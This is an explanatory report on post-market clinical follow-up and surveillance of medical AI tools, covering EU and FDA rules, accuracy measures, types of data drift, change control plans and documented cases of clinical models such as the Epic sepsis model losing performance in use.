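# Post-market clinical follow-up studies for medical AI that changes after release

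## How medical AI is approved and watched afterwards

European medical device regulation requires manufacturers to keep gathering clinical data about a device after release, following a written plan. This is called post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF), and it is part of post-market surveillance, the wider duty to collect and review experience with a device on sale. Medical artificial intelligence (AI) makes this duty harder to meet because an AI tool's accuracy depends on the patients, equipment and records around it, all of which change. A model that did well in tests at one hospital may do worse at another (Harvey, 2026, *Sharp focus*), and the decline can go unnoticed for months.

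The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 AI medical devices for the American market by December 2026, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026).

### When software counts as a medical device

A medical device is a product intended to prevent, diagnose, cure, treat or mitigate disease. Medical devices range from surgical masks to pacemakers, according to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Software intended for any of these purposes also qualifies. In the EU, whether software qualifies depends far more on what the manufacturer claims it does than on how it works, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a plain-language account of the official EU guidance.

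An archive that only stores and transmits scans is not a medical device, and neither is billing software or a search function that retrieves patient records without analysing them. *MDCG 2019-11 Applicability (SaMD Qualification)* lists software as a device if it looks for disease in patient data, recommends a treatment, calculates a drug dose or warns of deteriorating vital signs. The same language model can therefore power an office assistant that is not a device and a diagnostic assistant that is.

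The FDA does not treat certain decision support tools for clinicians as devices if clinicians can interpret the basis for the tools' advice (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A decade of review in global regulation and research*). These tools fall outside the device reporting rules described below, however widely hospitals use them.

### The manufacturer, the FDA and the notified bodies

The manufacturer does most of the work. It defines the intended purpose, tests the tool, runs a quality management system and, after release, collects complaints and reports serious events to the authorities.

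In the United States, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's evidence through one of three routes. For 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. De Novo, for novel devices of low to moderate risk, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, requires clinical evidence. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

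In the EU, notified bodies rather than a single agency assess medical devices. These are independent organisations, designated by national authorities, that check a manufacturer's documentation and quality system before the manufacturer may put the CE mark on its product and sell it. Manufacturers certify devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, themselves, while Classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body's review. Under Rule 11, the classification rule for software, a tool that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default, in IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in III if it could cause death. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule moved most AI-driven medical software into the higher classes.

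### Locked, adaptive and language-model-based tools

A locked tool keeps the same model until the manufacturer releases a new version. The usual example is software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* reports that by June 2022 the FDA's lists included 69 AI products for detection, diagnosis or triage, and that the manufacturers of eight products had submitted an improved version to the agency under the same name. A locked tool's accuracy can still change, because the patients and scanners can change.

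An adaptive tool is one whose model the manufacturer updates after release, through continuous learning or planned retraining. For example, a manufacturer might retrain an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) every six months on data from recent patients. In the United States, manufacturers can seek permission for such updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes they may make later without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on PCCPs for AI in December 2024. China is stricter, requiring manufacturers of self-learning software to lock the algorithm once it is on the market and resubmit it before any update.

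A tool built on a large language model might take a patient's own description of symptoms and draft advice on how urgently to seek care. It usually runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company. Whether the tool is locked or adaptive, its performance is also hard to measure. MedTech Dive reported that such tools may accept open-ended input, perform several tasks and give variable answers, which makes it hard to say where their intended use ends or to track a decline in performance.

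The FDA has not yet decided how to handle these products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until October 19. The paper suggests a risk framework, a "competency" test modelled loosely on the training of physicians, and several options for monitoring after release. The FDA says on its website that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

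### Five measures of accuracy

Someone has to choose a measure before they can say that a tool has become worse. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease according to the reference standard, the best available method of determining who has it (such as a biopsy). A tool predicts each patient's risk and raises an alert at 20% or above.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Alert? |
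|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 | Yes |
| 4% | 250 | 10 | 240 | No |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 | No |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 250 alerts |

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the tool raises an alert: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it stays silent: 730 of 900, or 81%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 80 of 250, or 32%.
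- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked patient with the disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly picked patient without it, with ties counting as half. The table yields 90,000 such pairs. The patient with the disease has the higher risk in 69,300 and ties in 13,400, so the AUROC is 76,000 divided by 90,000, or 0.84. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.
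- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of the 150 patients at 20%, 30 have the disease, which is exactly 20%. The other rows match too, so this tool is perfectly calibrated.

One measure can change while another stays the same. Suppose a clinic uses the tool for screening, and only 20 in 1,000 patients have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool now raises 16 correct alerts and about 185 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops from 32% to 8%. Or suppose the four predicted risks in the table became 80%, 40%, 8% and 4% for the same patients. The same people would trigger alerts, in the same order of risk, so the first four measures would not change. But calibration would be poor, and a patient whose predicted risk was 80% would have a real risk of 50%.

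### Passive reporting and active study

Regulators learn about problems after release in two ways. The National Academies' *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006) distinguishes passive surveillance, which relies on people sending in reports, from active surveillance, which seeks out information directly. Active surveillance may involve studying the tool's users or repeatedly analyzing health records, billing claims and registries.

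The main American scheme, Medical Device Reporting, is passive. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. According to GAO, hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but need not report malfunctions. The FDA may therefore never learn of a malfunction that has not yet hurt anyone unless a user chooses to complain or the manufacturer notices it on its own. Even then, the manufacturer must report it only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

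The FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files* page, and has long published them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it, because of under-reporting, unverified reports and missing figures on how often people use a device. It also warns against using the reports to judge whether event rates have changed over time, as they would if an AI tool's performance declined.

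In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for adverse event reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE in May. It publishes reports in real time and should make them easier to search. It did not change what companies must submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), so the gaps in the reports remain.

### What the FDA's database holds on AI

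In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined how well MAUDE serves AI devices. They found 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023 about 823 AI devices that the FDA had authorised in those years. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose meter with a smartphone app for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper's text states that more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, but their table does not support this, since the four largest product categories together account for 82%.

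The number of reports about a tool does not show how good it is. Some of the glucose meter reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. The two reports classed as deaths both concerned glucose meter users, and according to the reports, neither death had a known link to the device. A platform for remote monitoring of heart rhythms had only two reports, but both described a serious fault, a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Passive reporting did reveal this fault.

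The reports also lack details an investigator would need. All 943 were missing the location of the event. The date was missing from 298 (32%), compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%. In 610 reports, about two-thirds, there was no indication of whether the reporter was a health professional. If a tool fails at one hospital after it changes scanners, investigators cannot see the pattern from reports without a place or a date.

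Even complete report forms would miss many AI errors, because those errors cannot be identified from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease which the patient turns out not to have. That result alone does not show a malfunction, because the device left a 20% chance that the patient did not have the disease. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is miscalibrated. Detecting this requires looking at all 100 results together, and the reporting system takes in cases one at a time.

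Clinicians' behaviour also hides errors. Doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful may stop looking at it, and nothing in the rules prompts them to file a report. Nor do the rules prompt a report when a radiologist corrects a wrong marking before it affects care. The correction protects the patient but also removes the incident that might have led to a report.

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has extended its device problem reporting network to AI and says it has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The reporting network is still passive. The evaluation project would be active, but in November 2026 ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable.

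### What is known at release

Weak surveillance matters more because the evidence at release is often weak too. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and searched for trials linked to each. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

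Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit as their main endpoint, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, so hospitals often cannot learn from them how a tool performs on patients like their own.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its method supports. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they missed unregistered studies and any that the pages did not link. They also did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, which may be little better studied. The figure is higher under a broader definition of evidence. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reported on an analysis of 903 AI devices in which 55.9% had some clinical performance study at clearance. Much of that kind of evidence is retrospective, though. Of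 the 691 devices authorised up to 2023, 305 had summaries that gave the method of data collection, and 252 of those relied on retrospective data alone.

So most tools are released with an accuracy figure from stored cases and little or no evidence of what happened to patients. A larger trial before release would help, but not for long if the tool keeps changing. Abulibdeh and colleagues observe that the version under test may already be obsolete by the time a trial ends. Much of the evaluation is therefore left until after release, when regulators and manufacturers have four main instruments besides incident reports.

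In a PMCF study, the manufacturer collects clinical data on its own marketed device to answer questions set out in a plan. A registry is a standing database that records every eligible patient or use of a device, with outcomes, in the same form. In a periodic safety update report (PSUR), the manufacturer summarises its surveillance findings at fixed intervals and restates the balance of benefit and risk. Sentinel-style surveillance means repeated analysis of routine data from many sites, or intensive checking at a few chosen ones, to find problems early.

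## Ways a clinical AI tool's behaviour changes after release

Mathematically, a clinical AI tool is a function f. It takes inputs X, such as a scan or blood results, and returns an output f(X), which clinicians use as a guide to an outcome Y, such as whether the patient has cancer. Its accuracy depends on f and on the joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how X and Y occur together among the patients. Accuracy can therefore change either because someone alters f or because of drift, a change in P(X, Y) caused by changes in patients, equipment or medical practice.

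Manufacturers and hospitals can use inputs, outputs and verified outcomes, such as biopsy results, to look for a change. Inputs and outputs are available at once for every patient. Verified outcomes arrive later, cost more and often exist for only some patients, but some of the most important changes do not show up in inputs or outputs.

### Changes in patients, disease and diagnosis

Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. If the model had learned P(Y|X) perfectly, its risk estimates would stay correct. Real models learn it well only where they had many training examples, so accuracy falls as more patients come from groups with few examples.

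*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish et al., 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA. It describes a hypothetical tool that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech. The tool is trained on native English speakers from one region, and when doctors use it nationwide, it wrongly flags people with other accents and dialects. A hospital could detect this kind of drift by comparing data from its recent patients with the training data, but the comparison would not show how much accuracy had fallen.

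Target drift is a change in P(Y), how common the outcome is, while P(X|Y) stays the same. Inputs from sick patients are distributed as before, and so are inputs from healthy patients. Sensitivity and specificity stay fixed because each is a proportion within one of those groups, but positive predictive value (PPV) changes, as it did for the screening clinic in the previous section. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 patients before the prevalence of the disease falls from 10% to 2% and on another 10,000 afterwards.

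| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 200 |
| Patients without it | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 180 |
| False alerts | 900 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,800 | 1,160 |
| PPV | 50% | about 16% |

The formula is PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]. It gives 0.09 ÷ 0.18 in the first column and 0.018 ÷ 0.116 in the second. The tool is the same in both, but a doctor used to half of its alerts being correct now finds that about one in six is correct.

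The hospital would notice that the tool now raised alerts for 11.6% of patients instead of 18%, but it could not tell why from the tool's output alone. If prevalence had stayed at 10% and sensitivity had fallen to 26%, the tool would also have raised 1,160 alerts, 260 correct and 900 false, and it would have missed 740 sick patients. The hospital would need verified outcomes to tell whether prevalence or sensitivity had fallen.

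Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Sometimes the disease itself changes. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* gives the example of a tool that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms, which becomes less accurate when a new variant causes different ones. Sometimes only the definition changes, as when a new guideline moves the blood sugar threshold for diabetes and some patients change category. The tool's inputs and outputs can look the same after a change of definition, but comparing its outputs with outcomes verified under the new definition would reveal the problem.

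Events do not always fit one category. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that Covid-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and also weakened the link between infection and death. They classify its effect on early diagnostic models as covariate drift, reasoning that vaccination was a hidden variable. But for a model that does not take vaccination status as an input, P(Y|X) changed.

### Changes to the tool and its surroundings

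The function f changes when the manufacturer retrains the model, replaces it or moves the threshold for an alert. For the 1,000 patients in the previous section, lowering the threshold from 20% to 4% would raise sensitivity from 80% to 90% and reduce specificity from 81% to 54%. It is simpler to treat a new threshold as a change in f, because the patients and the disease have not changed, but Rotalinti and colleagues class it as concept drift.

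Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new cases loses what it learned from old ones. Guan and colleagues warn that the loss may affect rare conditions or particular groups of patients. It could easily go unnoticed if the model's average score improves.

A scanner upgrade can change an AI tool's input data even if the patient has not changed. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a case in which a software update to mammography equipment tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI tool. An upgrade to a record system can also change numerical inputs. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value becomes about 88 times larger.

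Upgrades like these often happen at one hospital at a time, so pooled figures dilute their effect. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) tested separate monitors for each site in a simulation with real breast cancer images. Each monitor compared batches of the model's outputs with a reference distribution. Every version of this scheme detected drift better than a central monitor of pooled outputs, improving the F1 score, which penalises both missed drifts and false alarms, by 1.4% to 10.3%. The monitors checked only for shifts in outputs, which may or may not mean a loss of accuracy.

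A tool built on a language model also depends on its prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request), any documents it retrieves, and the underlying foundation model. Editing the prompt or a hospital's library of guidelines can change the answers even if the model stays the same. The supplier may also replace the model. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

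Clinicians may also change how much they rely on a tool, which affects what happens to patients even if X, Y and f stay the same. Doctors who find that five alerts in six are false may begin to dismiss the correct ones too. Others trust a tool too much, like the doctors in the Alzheimer's example who believe it even when standard memory tests contradict it. Treatment after an alert can also prevent the predicted outcome and make a correct alert look false, an effect called performativity.

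| Change | Inputs | Outputs | Verified outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version or alert threshold | Do not show it | Show it, most clearly if both versions run on the same stored cases | Show whether the new version is better |
| Scanner or record-system upgrade | Show it quickly if each site checks its own | Often show a jump in the alert rate | Show the effect on accuracy, but late |
| New prompt, retrieval source or foundation model | Patient data do not show it | Show it if someone repeats a fixed set of questions | Show it if experts grade the answers |
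| Clinicians rely on the tool more or less | Do not show it | Do not show it | Do not show it in the tool's accuracy; a record of clinicians' decisions would |

The method used to check a tool can also change. Some developers use a second AI model, a "judge", to grade a tool's outputs. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), growing disagreement between the judge and clinicians may come from a change in the judge, the clinical tool or the mix of cases. In one of its examples, clinicians who audit an AI scribe, a tool that writes up consultations, find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay steady.

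### Detectable change and clinically significant change

With enough patients, a statistical test will detect almost any change. Suppose the average age of a tool's patients rises from 61.0 to 61.3 years, with a standard deviation of 15 years and 100,000 patients in each period. The difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, so a drift monitor would almost certainly raise an alarm, even though few doctors would care about a change that small.

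Rotalinti and colleagues make the same distinction for performance, arguing that large changes may not matter clinically while small ones may have serious consequences, particularly where they affect fairness between groups. They recommend judging a drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Size can be measured as a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error or the number of patients whose care would differ. The last measure captures effects that the others miss. For example, covariate drift can push many more patients over a treatment threshold without making the model worse at ranking them.

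The review advises manufacturers to set warning and action thresholds in advance. A sudden, large drift in a triage tool might justify suspending it, while a slow, small one in a screening tool might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. The review leaves each manufacturer to choose the numbers, and its chart of drift over time is illustrative and uses no real data.

The review suggests looking for the cause of a drift by checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels have. The first step is the hardest because it needs verified outcomes, and the review lists scarce labels and delayed outcomes among the unsolved problems. It also says that nobody can yet reliably tell how much each cause contributes when several act together. For instance, a sepsis alarm may prompt early treatment that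 simultaneously changes patients' vital signs, the tests that doctors order and the link between those signs and the diagnosis.

### Locked tools, adaptive tools and the version in a study

Locking a tool fixes its model, but the inputs it receives, how common each outcome is, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes can all still change. A locked tool's performance can therefore drift, and the tool needs updates to correct this. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, give several reasons why manufacturers seldom update such tools. Getting a new version approved was slow and expensive, privacy rules may have forced the manufacturer to delete the original training data, and there were no rules on when to update a tool or who should notice that it needed updating. They cite a finding that only 2% of AI devices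 authorised by the FDA reported any update with new data.

An adaptive tool can keep up with change, but a study of it may then describe a version that no longer exists. Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring disease of the lungs) from CT scans, is a recent example. Version 1 uses the scan alone. For version 2, the manufacturer, IMVARIA, added a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity was 41.0% for version 1 and 44.6% for version 2, and specificity was 86.6% and 88.0%. Version 2 met the manufacturer's preset criterion, which required the test to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more on either measure.

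The comparison isolates the change in f very well because the patients are identical, but for the same reason it cannot detect drift. The cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. A ten-point margin is also wide for a tool that found 41% of cases.

Version 2 of Fibresolve used the version 1 model for 29 of the 300 patients because their lung capacity was missing. A follow-up study would therefore need to record, for every patient, which version was installed and which model produced the result.

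### Predetermined change control plans

IMVARIA did not need a new application for version 2 because it made the change under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain, and the current version (2025) keeps them.

1. The manufacturer writes a Description of Modifications, a short list of specific planned changes. For each one it states whether software or people will make the change, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come.
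2. It writes a Modification Protocol, which explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The protocol fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps test data away from the developers.
3. It writes an Impact Assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application and authorises the two together.
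5. After release, the manufacturer makes a listed change and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer documents the change, updates the labelling and informs users, with no new application. If it fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the change does not go ahead.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update were allowed to lose three percentage points of sensitivity relative to the one before, a tool could fall from 90% to 75% over five updates while passing every comparison with the previous version.

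The guidance gives hypothetical examples of changes that a plan does not cover. A manufacturer with a plan to reduce false alarms from a patient monitor may retrain the model for that purpose. If the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability. A manufacturer also needs a new application if it retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

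A plan covers changes that the manufacturer foresees and makes itself, but the patients and the disease can still change. Drift can trigger retraining under a plan only if someone observes it, and the non-binding guidance lets a manufacturer explain why it needs no special plan for monitoring real-world performance. A plan also does not control whether a supplier replaces a foundation model, a problem that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises but does not settle.

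Plans that allow local adaptation may also make follow-up harder, because hospitals may end up with different versions of the same product, and a study that pools their results would average over several tools. When an update arrives, the NHS guidance makes hospitals responsible, together with the developer, for assessing its effect.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 (16.7%) of 168 AI devices from 2024 included a plan for future changes. Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes that the manufacturer defined in advance do not require a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, and that its concept of a "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the medical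 device rules. The European Commission has since proposed letting notified bodies agree such plans with manufacturers, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

### Deciding whether to release an update

A plan requires a pass mark but leaves the manufacturer to decide what to do with a borderline result, or with a version in use that has begun to fail. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for both. Each candidate version receives one of four decisions: approve, approve with closer monitoring, send to clinicians for review, or reject. A separate alarm covers the version that hospitals are already using. The system tests candidates on a fixed "golden" set of cases that never enters training and on a "drifting" set of recent cases, which join the training data for the next round.

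The researchers tried this on hospital records for sepsis prediction, with 4,067 of 20,336 patients in the golden set, and simulated 11 rounds of updating. The rules approved eight candidates, approved one with closer monitoring, sent one for review and rejected the last because its sensitivity was 42.8%, well below the minimum of 65%. The alarm went off twice. The first time, a good replacement was ready, so the hospital could have switched. The second time, in the final round, the released model was failing and the rules had just rejected its replacement, so a hospital in that position might have to turn the tool off.

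Keeping the two judgements separate is useful because a PCCP's tests mainly concern the new version. However, the thresholds in *AEGIS* are illustrative, and no hospital used the system on live patients. The fixed set is also less reliable under concept drift. If a new guideline changes how sepsis is diagnosed, the golden cases will still have the old labels, and a model that has correctly learned the new definition could score worse on them than the outdated one. Someone would have to relabel the cases, and the new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones.

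## Documented cases of clinical AI getting worse in use

A clinical tool has declined at a hospital only if it once performed better there. If it did well in the developer's tests but never at that hospital, the problem is poor transfer, which the hospital can find with a single test before it switches the tool on. Finding a decline requires measuring the tool at least twice in the same way, and many reports of failing medical AI contain only one measurement.

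### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a level the hospital has chosen.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The AUROC was only 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis. It identified only 183 sepsis patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in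 time, so it added little to what doctors already knew.

Epic had reported better results for its sepsis model than the University of Michigan found. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes that the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan data end before the pandemic and include no earlier period in which the model did well, so they are evidence of poor transfer or an over-optimistic original test, but not of decline.

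The sepsis model's behaviour changed in spring 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned the dates by the first Covid-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every system and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
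|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column comes from empty beds. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the patients least likely to trigger an alert. If nothing else had changed, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so the empty beds explain a little under half of the increase. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day, a rise of 43%, when nurses had little time to answer them.

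After nurses complained, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, call the alerts spurious. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a form of concept drift.

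That explanation is plausible, but neither account includes a measurement of the model's accuracy in those weeks. More than a quarter of Covid-19 patients admitted in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection. They measured a heavier workload, but the claim that the model became less accurate is based on the judgement of the clinicians who used it.

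Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version is a different type of model and is trained on each hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and ran the first version silently on the same patients. All four systems, including Michigan, had used the first version for live alerts until they installed the second, so Michigan's switch-off in 2020 was temporary.

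The new version of the sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across sites, and the old version between 0.65 and 0.84. The old version's formula is identical everywhere, so the spread in its results reflects differences between the hospitals. The new version did better at every site, but its results still varied between hospitals despite local training. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to set its alert level at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those levels, 13% of Michigan's alerts would be correct, compared with 25% of Emory's.

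These figures cover the first two months after Emory installed the new version and the first 17 months after Oregon Health & Science University did. They cannot show how long the improvement will last. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### A cancer model that flagged fewer patients

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses a model called Conversation Connect to estimate the risk that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. The model uses 159 items from the previous six months of the patient's record. If the estimated risk is 10% or more, the software prompts the doctor to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care.

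During the pandemic, more patients saw their doctors by video and fewer had blood tests. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments from January 2019 to December 2020.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
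| Appointments with no earlier laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Appointments flagged as high-risk | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| False negative rate | 41.0% | 57.5% |

The false negative rate is the share of patients dying within 180 days whom the model had not flagged. Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were similar in the two periods, so the model was missing people it would previously have flagged. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for patients with no test results and 14.0% for patients with some. Patients without tests may be healthier on average, but the model also had less evidence that they were ill.

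The growing share of patients with no earlier tests explains at most 2.7 of the 6.5 percentage points by which the flagging rate fell. This upper limit assumes that before the pandemic the model flagged only patients with earlier tests. They accounted for 82.3% of appointments, so it must have flagged 42% of them to reach 34.7% overall. In late 2020 they accounted for 75.9% of appointments, and flagging 42% of them would have given 32.0% overall. The actual figure was 28.2%. Video appointments and patients who had some tests but fewer than usual may account for some of the rest.

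The final version of the study is more cautious than the preprint. According to the summary of *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the fall in high-risk flags was substantial and lasting, but calibration and overall discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) did not decline markedly. Both can be true because many patients have a risk close to the 10% cut-off, so a small downward shift in their scores can take them below it while leaving the ranking nearly unchanged. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC, a measure of discrimination, would probably have concluded that the model was fine.

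The researchers found the problem by comparing later figures with the pre-pandemic trend. They posted the preprint in March 2022, two years after the pandemic began. Doctors were unlikely to notice the problem themselves, because the sign of failure was a missing prompt.

### The veterans' risk score

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans, calculates a Care Assessment Needs score for more than five million people every week. The score ranks all these patients from 0 to 99 by their estimated chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. In January 2019, the VA began using version 2.5, which it had trained on records from 2016.

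In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the algorithm's scores for December of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to patients over the next 90 days. They counted patients ranked 90 or higher as high-risk. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Scores from December | Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | High-risk, correctly | High-risk, wrongly | Positive predictive value |
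|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 1.82% | 8.17% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 1.87% | 8.13% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 1.84% | 8.15% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 1.57% | 8.42% | 16% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 1.42% | 8.57% | 14% |

The researchers estimated that the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over the whole period, resulting in 18,288 more false positives. Sensitivity stayed close to 48%.

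The fall in the outcome rate accounts for nearly all of the drop in positive predictive value. The score always puts about 10% of patients in the high-risk group, however healthy the population is. In 2016, that group included 48.4% of the patients who were later admitted or died. In 2020, 2.97% of patients had one of these outcomes. If the high-risk group had again included 48.4% of them, they would have made up 1.44% of all patients, or 14.4% of the high-risk group. This is almost exactly the positive predictive value the researchers observed.

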